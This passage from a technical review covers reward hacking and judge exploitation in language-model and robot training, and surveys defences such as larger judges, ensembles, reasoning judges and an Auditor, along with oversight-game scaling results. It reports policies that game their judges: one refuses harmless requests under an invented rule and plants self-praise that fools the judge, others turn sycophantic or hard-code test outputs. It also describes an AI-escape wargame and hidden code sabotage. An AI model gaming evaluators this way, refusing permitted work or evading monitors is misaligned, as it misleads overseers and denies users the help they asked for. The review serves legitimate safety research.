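Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20. A larger reward model has a similar effect. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a single $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count.

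Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data for only up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ did, both to improve the true reward and to overoptimize, so KL divergence can be used to compare optimization pressure only within one method.

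The true reward in these experiments is itself a score from a large model. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge" from ten answers. From 100 answers it selected a sentence about a tornado, which the large model scored below the starting policy's average. From 30,000 it selected a claim about potholes, which the large model scored higher than the sponge. At least some of the gain under heavy optimization may therefore be due to errors in the large model's scores.

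### A larger policy against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization. The true reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not exploit the reward model sooner. The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was also nearly the same for both. The reward model had 12 million parameters, and one with 3 billion gave similar results. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had moved less far from its starting point.

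They tentatively explain this with the view of Korbak, Perez and Buckley that training with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian updating from the starting policy. On that view, a larger policy starts out as a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it learned from, but does not optimize more strongly against the judge.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are little evidence for a trend. They also warn that their curves may no longer hold once policies can actively manipulate the reward model, which they did not expect of their own policies. Wang writes that Gao and colleagues found the policy-size result to contradict other internal findings, but the remark in their paper is about how many comparisons reward models of different sizes need before they start to improve.

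### How many labels a given amount of optimization needs

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons behind a reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. An annotator compares $M$ pairs of answers. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy chooses among the relevant answers and may move at most $K$, measured in KL divergence, from a starting policy that ignores rewards. Its average gain in true reward then satisfies

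$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Both terms come from how good the best of several random draws can be. Choosing the best of $n$ equally likely answers takes a KL divergence of $\ln n$, and the best of $n$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean, which gives the term with $K$. The other term comes from the number of answers compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so even a perfect policy can do no better than the best of those $2pM$.

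If one answer in twenty is relevant and the annotator makes 1,000 comparisons, $\ln(1+2pM)$ is 4.6. The gain cannot exceed $3.0\sigma$, and a KL divergence above 4.6 does not raise this limit. With 10,000 comparisons, the useful KL divergence rises to 6.9 and the limit to $3.7\sigma$, about 22% higher.

The formula levels off at high KL divergence, but the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The proof that a policy can come within a constant factor of the limit uses a judge whose score is the best possible estimate of the true reward, given the comparisons. Raising the average score from such a judge raises the average true reward by the same amount, so more optimization never lowers it. The fall must therefore come from reward models whose estimates are worse than their data allow, for example because they overrate unusual answers that they have no basis for scoring.

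Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as judges. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest judge, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while $M$ itself explained 57.1%. But $\ln M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. For the two larger judges, statistical tests favoured the square root. These results support the slow growth well and the exact formula somewhat less well.

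Aouad and colleagues generated all the answers with a single 4-billion-parameter policy, which they did not train further. Their result is therefore about strength in the sense of optimization pressure, not policy size.

### What carries over to prompted judges

Both sets of experiments used trained reward models, which differ from a chat model prompted to judge answers. The rule for $M$ does not apply to a prompted judge, which has no corresponding count of training comparisons. A prompted judge's score also often lies between 0 and 1, which limits the reward a policy can get from an extreme error. The trained reward models learned from answers like those of the starting policy, so they were presumably most accurate on such answers, and they became less reliable as the policy moved away from them. A prompted judge can be badly wrong about ordinary answers from the beginning. Wang makes this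 distinction. In Wang's runs, the judge accepted more and more answers while accuracy on held-out problems hardly improved, so there was no clear peak at which to stop training.

The arithmetic of KL divergence does carry over, because it does not depend on the judge. The rise and fall of the true reward apparently carries over too, at least when the prompted judge has also been trained. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models to imitate the scores of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, then used them as judges to train policies. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the policies eventually earned close to the maximum from them, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same policies rose and then fell.

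### When honest success protects a judge

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a policy's correct answers and 10% of its ordinary wrong ones. If the policy solves a share $s$ of problems, the judge accepts a share $0.1+0.8s$ of its answers. The policy also occasionally uses a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time. The trick beats the average answer when $0.1+0.8s<0.6$, which means the policy solves fewer than 62.5% of the problems. Above that level, training would slowly remove the trick.

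This protection has two limits. First, a trick that the judge accepts 95% of the time beats the average answer at any skill level, because the judge accepts only 90% of correct answers. Second, the protection depends on the policy's success rate on its training problems. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, and a developer who gives a stronger policy harder problems lowers its success rate again.

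The opposing argument is that a policy that knows more about how graders think, or writes more persuasively, has more ways to earn undeserved credit. These tricks may be subtler than a lone brace and harder for an experimenter to list in advance. Lyu and colleagues' small policy hardly ever produced tricks until the researchers planted them, and nobody knows how often a larger policy would produce them.

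The two arguments are compatible. A stronger policy could use fewer tricks on most problems and still discover a trick, beyond a weaker policy's ability, that increases its reward even on easy problems.

### Experiments that vary the size of the policy

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their experiment on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At every size, the share of newly credited criteria that the three frontier models rejected started at about the same level and rose by about 25 percentage points. The judge gave all three policies similar final scores, but the frontier models gave the larger policies higher scores, so more of the larger policies' reward was deserved. The frontier models' scores peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, step 200 for the middle one, and step 400, the end of its training, for the largest.

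The larger policies kept more of their real improvement, but the new credit they gained late in training was undeserved just as often as the smaller policies' was. The error bars cover the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs, so small differences between policy sizes mean little.

Other comparisons also favour larger policies, including one by Yao and colleagues that used rule-based rewards. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports the most pronounced stylistic shortcuts in the smallest Qwen policy, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Nearly all of that policy's replies opened with the word "Unfortunately". But many of these replies were truthful, and GPT-4o did the scoring, so this is evidence of a narrow style, not necessarily of wrong answers that fooled a judge.

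*SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between coding agents' results on visible tests and on hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden ones. The paper attributes this to stronger models understanding what the program was supposed to do, so they rely less on code that fits only the visible tests. The strongest models still had a gap. The result supports the argument that stronger models exploit less because they can succeed honestly. But confident writing can't change the result of a fixed test suite, so the finding doesn't rule out that stronger models are better at misleading a language model.

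Some results point the other way or in no clear direction. When Hong and colleagues trained image generators on the HPS score, the small model's images became more realistic and the large model's less so. Wang compared policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Whether the larger one fooled the judge sooner depended on the judge and on the threshold for counting it as fooled. Wang also describes an unpublished experiment by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025) on creative writing, with policies and judges between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The judge's size mattered most in that experiment, even when the judge was already far larger than the policy.

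In all these comparisons, the larger policies also start out more skilled, so we cannot separate the effect of a policy's honest success from the effect of its wider range of tricks. An experiment could separate them by choosing problems for each policy so that all the policies have the same success rate. If the larger policies then exploited the judge more, their wider range of tricks would be the likely cause.

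### Experiments that vary the length of training

The evidence on longer training is more consistent. Exploitation grew during training in Luo and colleagues' robot runs, in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weaker judge, and in most of Wang, Hao and colleagues' runs with planted biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that their policies would have needed a much longer run to exploit the other biases.

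Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps. Their other judges reasoned before giving a score. Policies trained on these judges improved slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps, according to GPT-OSS-120B, which served as the true reward. Their scores then rose much faster, which a shorter run would have missed. The researchers read roughly 100 answers from a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters. In all of them, the policy declined a harmless request and argued within the answer that this was the right response.

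This policy succeeded by the experiment's own measure, because GPT-OSS-120B also gave the policy's answers high scores. On a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Both judges are much more capable than the policy, but neither detected the problem, which became clear only from reading the answers.

Two other policies, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, were trained the same way but did worse on that benchmark. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the policies' starting models.

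## What makes a judge harder to exploit

The simplest change developers can make to a judge is to use a larger model. Rocamonde and colleagues expected most of CLIP's limitations as a judge to disappear as vision-language models grew. Developers can also let the judge reason before it scores, combine several judges, or retrain the judge as the policy changes. Most of these changes make a judge more accurate on a fixed set of examples, but that accuracy is weak evidence that the judge will stay reliable once a policy trains against it.

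### Larger CLIP judges and the kneeling robot

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a humanoid in the MuJoCo simulator on eight poses, each described to CLIP in one sentence. With the largest public CLIP model, the humanoid succeeded in every test attempt at five of them: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and it never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts per task and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

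The kneeling experiment also included three smaller CLIP models as judges. No robot trained on them ever knelt, while the largest model gave 100% success, though there were only two runs per model. The robot's body was able to kneel, so the smaller judges were at fault, but the paper doesn't report how highly they scored the failed poses. The robots may have found a wrong pose that scored well, or the scores may have given them too little guidance.

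To measure the judges without training a policy, Rocamonde and colleagues used EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions directly:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho\big(\mathcal C(R_1),\mathcal C(R_2)\big)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations. The operation $\mathcal C$ first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best. If both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, $\mathcal C$ subtracts a constant, which does not change the correlation. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The comparison reward was a person's label, 1 if the robot was kneeling in the image and 0 if not.

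The distance to the human labels shrank almost linearly with the logarithm of CLIP's size, but success at kneeling jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. This may be because a trained robot settles on the highest-scoring pose it can reach. Suppose one judge gives 0.25 to a crouch and 0.24 to kneeling, and a slightly better judge gives 0.26 to the crouch and 0.27 to kneeling. The correlation with the labels is nearly the same for both judges, but the highest-scoring pose changes from the crouch to kneeling.

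EPIC distance also depends on the situations used to compute it, so it can be low before training and much higher afterwards. In the drawer example, the judge's scores correlate at 0.75 with true success over the untrained robot's 100 attempts, which gives a distance of 0.35. After training on the judge, the robot hides the gap from the camera in 40 of 100 attempts. Over those 100 attempts, the same frozen judge's scores correlate at only 0.37 with true success, which gives a distance of 0.56.

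### Removing irrelevant parts of the image

The variant of the CLIP reward with a neutral sentence is an attempt to improve a judge without enlarging it. Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be the vectors of the goal sentence, the neutral sentence and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

$$r(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\lVert\alpha\,\text{proj}_L(s)+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\big\rVert^2$$

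where $\text{proj}_L(s)$ is the point on the line closest to $s$. The gap between $s$ and that point is perpendicular to the line, so Pythagoras' theorem splits the reward into two penalties:

$$r(s)=1-\tfrac12\,d_{\text{along}}^2-\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\,d_{\text{off}}^2$$

Here $d_{\text{along}}$ is the distance along the line from the projected image to the goal, and $d_{\text{off}}$ is the image's distance from that line. With $\alpha=0$ the formula gives the plain cosine. The second penalty shrinks to a quarter of its full size at $\alpha=0.5$ and disappears at $\alpha=1$.

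For kneeling, this brought the reward closer to the human labels at every model size, most of all for the small models. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ usually worked better than 0 or 1. Rocamonde and colleagues didn't test whether this method makes CLIP harder to exploit, and judging by the formula, it could make exploitation harder or easier. The agent gains less from changes unrelated to the task, such as a different background. But at a high $\alpha$, a very strange image loses almost no reward for being strange, as long as it sits at the right point along the line.

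Changing the images given to the judge also made a large difference. With the simulator's default graphics and camera, a robot trained with the largest CLIP model as its judge knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The same judge can work badly or very well depending on how closely its input resembles the photographs it was trained on.

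### No hacking within the training budget

Baumli and colleagues compared CLIP-type judges with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters in Playhouse, a simulated home where an agent has to find, lift and move objects. On a fixed set of recorded attempts, larger judges had better precision (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded) for a given recall (the share of successes accepted). Agents trained on larger judges also earned more true reward on tasks held out from training.

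A judge's precision, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes, depends on how often the policy succeeds. A judge that accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures has a precision of about 95% when the policy succeeds in half of its attempts, but only about 49% when the policy succeeds in 5% of them. Baumli and colleagues started from an untrained agent, so the judge's errors probably mattered most early in training, when real successes were rare.

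They report no reward hacking, meaning no overoptimization, within their training budget, but the judge's reward differed systematically from the true reward throughout. Luo and colleagues' drawer robot would also have passed this test, because its successes rose along with its wrong-drawer openings. Without a run trained on the true reward or a count of the failures the judge accepted, the result rules out a collapse but not exploitation.

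The evidence from Rocamonde and colleagues is slightly stronger in one respect. For each task, they tested the checkpoint with the highest CLIP score across four runs, where exploitation should be easiest to find, and in five tasks the robot did what the sentence described. They call CLIP judges "remarkably robust" if the model is large enough, but in their conclusion they leave robustness against optimization pressure to future work. A good reward for a few simple poses doesn't settle that question.

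### Larger judges under longer training

To test how a judge's size affects how easily it is exploited under optimization, Wang trained policies on school maths problems against frozen judges from three model families. At the start, Wang set each judge's cut-off to accept 80% of the policy's correct answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted from the policy with 0.5 billion parameters.

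| Judge | Before training | Steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Within each family, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Across families, size was a poor predictor: the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended between 47% and 89%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at about the same level as an OLMo model more than twice its size, and both started at 27%. In the Llama and OLMo families, the larger and smaller models come from different releases, so the improvement may not be due to size alone.

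The maths judges gave one-word verdicts. Liu and colleagues found much the same on open-ended requests, using judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that gave a score from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. Policies trained on the larger judges reached higher peak scores from GPT-OSS-120B, and their scores started to decline later. By the end of training, all of them were severely hacking their judges, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent this.

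These results fit the curves of Gao and colleagues, in which true reward still peaks with a larger reward model, but after more optimization. A developer can benefit from the later peak only by stopping training near it. Finding the peak requires a true reward, or at least a judge that the policy hasn't trained against.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu and colleagues also trained judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They first trained these judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and scores, then used GRPO to reward them for matching its scores, which mostly improved their formatting. The table compares several judges on their agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column describes how GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies trained with each judge.

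| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| The same, given a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained by GRPO only | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4 billion, reasoning, with the imitation stage | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with the imitation stage | 89.3 | Keep rising |

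The 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge with a rubric did, but it trained policies that GPT-OSS-120B rated much higher. A developer therefore couldn't have used agreement on a fixed test set to choose the better judge for training. Judges that had learned to write about 43 tokens of reasoning were hacked more severely than those that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote almost 1,000 did better than both. Performance still declined during training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that reasoned, but less than with its counterpart that didn't.

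However, the policies that scored best had not learned to help users. The Llama policy described earlier, which declined harmless requests, was trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on personal habits. The policy replied that platform rules forbade it to write text, then added a line marking the end of its response. Below that line it wrote a comment praising the refusal as correct and clearly explained, then an invented rule prohibiting exactly this request. GPT-OSS-120B cited the invented rule in its reasoning, repeated the praise, found no adversarial content and scored the response 9 out of 9.

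Liu and colleagues had already added rules against such tricks to the judge's prompt after a preliminary study. They then wrote further rules aimed at this particular pattern, but GPT-OSS-120B still missed it. The judge reasoned at length but treated the policy's own text as evidence of what the rules were. After training, the policy was worse at giving the user an essay than it had been before.

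The small judge learned to reason from GPT-OSS-120B, so it may also have learned its blind spot. If so, the rising scores reflect mistakes the two judges share and aren't evidence that the small judge is hard to fool. The judges trained with GRPO alone didn't share GPT-OSS-120B's way of reasoning, and the answers that fooled them mostly didn't fool GPT-OSS-120B.

Training with judges that compare two answers led to a similar result. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. A policy trained this way with a reasoning judge learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1, an outside judge, tended to treat these as the user's real requirements and marked the competing answer down for ignoring them. With only 8 billion parameters, the policy scored 86.2% on a benchmark of hard prompts, about the same as OpenAI's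 o3 at 86.8%.

### Story judges and the reference they imitate

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the opposite result on reasoning. According to Wang, ICLR 2026 rejected an earlier version. The October 2026 version discusses its limitations at length.

For this creative-writing task, the reference was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 further pairs. Judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then learned from the reference's choices, either giving only a verdict or reasoning first. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained against these judges using online direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the policy writes two stories for the same prompt, the judge picks one, and training makes the chosen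 story more likely relative to the other.

Before policy training, judges that reasoned agreed with the reference more often than judges that gave only a verdict, at every size. After training, the policies trained with verdict-only judges were better in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the reference. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in three on the usual scale. The lead was clearly above zero in five of the eight matched comparisons.

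One reasoning judge produced a better policy after 250 steps of its own training than after 300, even though its agreement with the reference rose from 79.2% to 82.3%. In another comparison, the policy trained on a reasoning judge climbed to 803 points and then fell to 501. A policy trained for just as long on a version of the same judge that had not been trained to judge ended at 542.

Raychev and colleagues found large gains from bigger judges, including judges larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave only verdicts, the peak score rose from 1,488 points with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Reasoning judges improved less regularly with size, and the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one. In the new version's fit over all runs with verdict-only judges, each doubling of the judge's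 size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and each doubling of the policy's size with a gain of 176. These results don't quite support Wang's account of the earlier version, which described the judge's size as the most decisive factor. However, some of the gain from larger policies is probably not due to training, because larger models write better stories to begin with.

Larger policies also peaked sooner when the judge reasoned. Against a 4-billion-parameter judge, the two smallest policies were still near their peak when the run ended, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Larger policies may find the judge's errors earlier, as Raychev and colleagues suggest, or they may simply learn faster.

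These experiments and those of Liu and colleagues seem to give opposite results on whether reasoning helps a judge, but the choice of reference may explain much of the difference. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it scores, and the judges that imitated its reasoning did better. For the stories, where the reference gives only a verdict, the judges that imitated its verdicts did better. The story judges that reasoned had been trained with GRPO, without examples of reasoning to imitate, and Liu and colleagues also got poor results from judges trained that way. In both cases, a judge did well when it was trained to work as the reference does.

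Raychev and colleagues considered this possibility for their own result and couldn't rule it out. They had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, and it preferred the story from the verdict-only policy in 42, which is no better than chance. The winning policies had also become repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the best policy's stories opened with the same line, which a reference that judges one pair at a time can't penalise.

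### Several judges instead of one

In an ensemble, the policy trains on a combination of several judges' scores, such as the average. If one judge overrates an answer, another may not. Wang cites Coste and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed ensembles of reward models as a remedy for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured.

How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's error on an answer has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $c$. The error of the average of $n$ judges then has variance

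$$\sigma^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

Averaging four judges cuts the error variance to 25% of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated ($c=0$), but only to 62.5% if $c=0.5$. At $c=0.5$, no number of judges can bring it below 50%. Training then pushes the policy toward the remaining errors, which the judges share.

Asking the same judge several times, as Kenton and colleagues do, helps even less. It makes the reward steadier, but a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time still earns 0.6 on average whether the judge votes once or eight times, so the policy gains just as much by using it.

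An ensemble of judges is most useful when its members work in different ways. When Luo and colleagues trained a robot on rewards from either Robometer or RoboReward-8B, it learned to open the wrong drawer, so averaging the two would probably have led to the same mistake. Training on LIV did not, so adding LIV might have helped. Several copies of one model with different random seeds may differ very little.

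Results with trained reward models are consistent with this. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of these models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### An auditor that reads the judge's internals

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble with the paper's own method, which adds a detector to a single frozen reward model. In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to earn high scores from the reward model by any means. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's last hidden layer and learns to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects hacking, so each has to improve against the other.

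The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. Beigi and colleagues sort them with two quantities. Each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The excess reward $G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. The alignment $C$ is the cosine between two directions in the hidden layer, from the rejected answer to the preferred one and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. The suspicion score is

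$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

If the rejected answer scores 0.2, the preferred one 0.6 and the Hacker's 0.9, then $G=0.75$. If $C=0.9$, the Hacker's answer has improved in the direction that people prefer, and $S$ is only 0.075. If $C=0.2$, it got the extra score in some other way, and $S$ is 0.6.

In the second stage, a fresh policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by $A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate and $\gamma$ sets the severity of the penalty. Among high-scoring answers, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma=2$, a score of 0.9 becomes about 0.71 for a typical genuine answer and 0.04 for a typical exploit.

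The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy is the share of cases in which the model gave up a correct answer because the user disagreed. Test gaming is the share of programs that GPT-4 classified as written to pass the visible tests by trickery, such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Test gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
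| None beyond the starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained where an ensemble disagreed | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
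| Reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The ensemble removed about half of the rise in sycophancy and less than a third of the rise in test gaming, and it reduced helpfulness considerably. Retraining on the disagreements, which Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2025, did somewhat better, and retraining on the Hacker's answers reduced both problems further. Beigi and colleagues attribute the ensemble's weakness to its members' shared preference data, as the variance formula suggests. The members learn the same biases from that data, so they don't disagree about answers that exploit those biases.

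The Auditor did best on every measure in the table except helpfulness, where it came within a point of the unprotected reward model. But test gaming was still almost five times as common as before training. The Auditor also needs access to the reward model's hidden layer, so it can't protect a judge that a developer uses through a commercial interface. And because it looks for scores earned in a direction that people's preferences don't explain, a flattering answer looks genuine if the preference data favor flattery.

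Detection also transferred poorly between some kinds of exploit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padded answers almost as well as sycophancy, with an AUROC of at least 0.75, but its AUROC on test gaming was 0.58, compared with 0.84 for an Auditor trained on test gaming. The exploits transferred more easily than detection did. A Hacker trained only on gaming tests became sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy.

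Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time repair that the policy eventually gets around, while the Auditor monitors the policy throughout training. But they freeze the Auditor in the second stage, so it is also a one-time repair. They expect it to keep working because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it. It is an open question whether it would hold up in a much longer run or against a policy stronger than the Hacker.

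### Retraining the judge as the policy changes

As the policy changes, its answers become less like those a frozen judge was trained on. One remedy is to keep training the judge on the policy's current answers. *LM as RM* reports that, across maths, physics and instruction-following, judges trained on the policy's own answers produced better policies than judges trained on other models' answers. They also beat judges that were only prompted, including the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

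Retraining a judge makes it harder to exploit only if the new training examples include the exploits, with correct labels. The fine-tuned maths judge of Huang, Zeng and colleagues was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers but easier to exploit with empty ones.

Even then, each repair may delay exploitation only briefly, as Lyu and colleagues found when they blocked single tricks. Their exposure measure suggests why. Suppose a trick takes over once the policy has been rewarded for it about 300 times, and three tricks have exposures of 6, 5 and 0.5 rewarded uses per step. The first takes over at step 50. If the judge rejects it from the start, the second takes over at step 60. If the judge rejects both, the third takes over at step 600. Repairs therefore add little delay until they cover every trick that the policy produces often, and after that the next repair can add much more.

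Getting correct labels for retraining the judge is harder. According to the rule of Aouad and colleagues, adding more comparisons of the same kind improves the judge only slowly, and people can check only a small share of a policy's answers. A stronger model can label far more, but the judge then learns that model's errors. GPT-OSS-120B would have labelled the invented refusals as excellent, so retraining the judge on its labels would have reinforced those refusals.

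Some remedies change the judge's input without changing its weights. In the robot experiments, adding a second camera, rewriting the instruction and re-rendering the scenes each removed errors the same judge had made before. For text, Kenton and colleagues train a second model to criticise the policy's answer before the judge evaluates it.

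## Whether the gap between policy and judge decides

There are two rival accounts of what determines exploitation. In the gap account, it depends on how far the judge's skill exceeds the policy's. A judge well ahead of its policy catches most of the policy's mistakes, but it catches fewer as the gap narrows. In the judge account, exploitation depends on the judge's own errors, which both weak and strong policies can exploit.

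Experiments that change only the judge cannot distinguish the gap account from the judge account. A weaker judge makes more errors and also has a smaller lead over the policy, so both accounts predict more exploitation. Distinguishing them requires a crossed design, in which several policies each train against several judges. Suppose two policies solve 40% and 60% of some problems, and two judges solve 50% and 70%. The judge leads by 10 points both when the weaker policy trains against the weaker judge and when the stronger policy trains against the stronger judge. The gap account predicts equal exploitation in these two pairings, while the judge account predicts more with the weaker judge. If both policies train against the weaker judge, its lead is +10 points over the weaker policy and −10 points over the stronger one, so the gap account predicts more exploitation by the stronger policy,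 while the judge account predicts equal exploitation.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

The most explicit model of the gap comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and an opponent, which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer is rated $E_G$ and the opponent $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

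$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Only the difference between the ratings matters.

However, these ratings measure skill at one game, and each model has a separate rating for each role. Engels and colleagues relate both to the model's general skill, for which they use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. In their model, a game rating is flat until general skill reaches some minimum, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once further skill stops helping, as it does in tic-tac-toe. On the rising part, with general skills $g_G$ and $g_H$, the difference is

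$$E_H-E_G=(a_H-a_G)+m_H\,g_H-m_G\,g_G$$

where the $a$ terms are constants and the $m$ terms are the slopes of the two lines. If the slopes are equal, the outcome depends only on the difference in general skill, as in the gap account. If $m_H$ is zero, the opponent's skill drops out and only the overseer's matters, as in the judge account.

The researchers estimated the slopes by having language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, where five villagers look for a hidden killer, both sides' ratings rose with general skill, and the villagers' rose faster. In Debate, where a judge chooses between two opposing arguments, the judge's rating rose and the debaters' stayed flat on a set of factual questions. In a wargame about an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the monitor's rating rose and the AI's hardly changed. In the fourth game, one model hid a malicious change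 in a program and another inspected the code. The hider's rating rose steeply and the inspector's only slightly.

Two of the four games therefore look more like the judge account than the gap account. In the code game, the opponent's skill mattered most, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote malicious changes that worked. Among the changes that worked, those by stronger models escaped detection no more often. In Debate, the rating was flat because the same model apparently argued both sides, so its extra skill helped the true answer as much as the false one, whereas a policy that trains alone against a judge has no opponent arguing the other side.

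At a difference of 400 points in general skill, the overseer's estimated chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the wargame. These figures assume the best possible chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, with every link succeeding. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The chances fell further at larger differences, so the claim that oversight gets harder as the gap grows is well supported within these games. But the models only followed prompts and did not train against an overseer. Thousands of rewarded attempts may uncover errors that a model told to deceive would never think of.

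### A frozen judge that its policy overtakes

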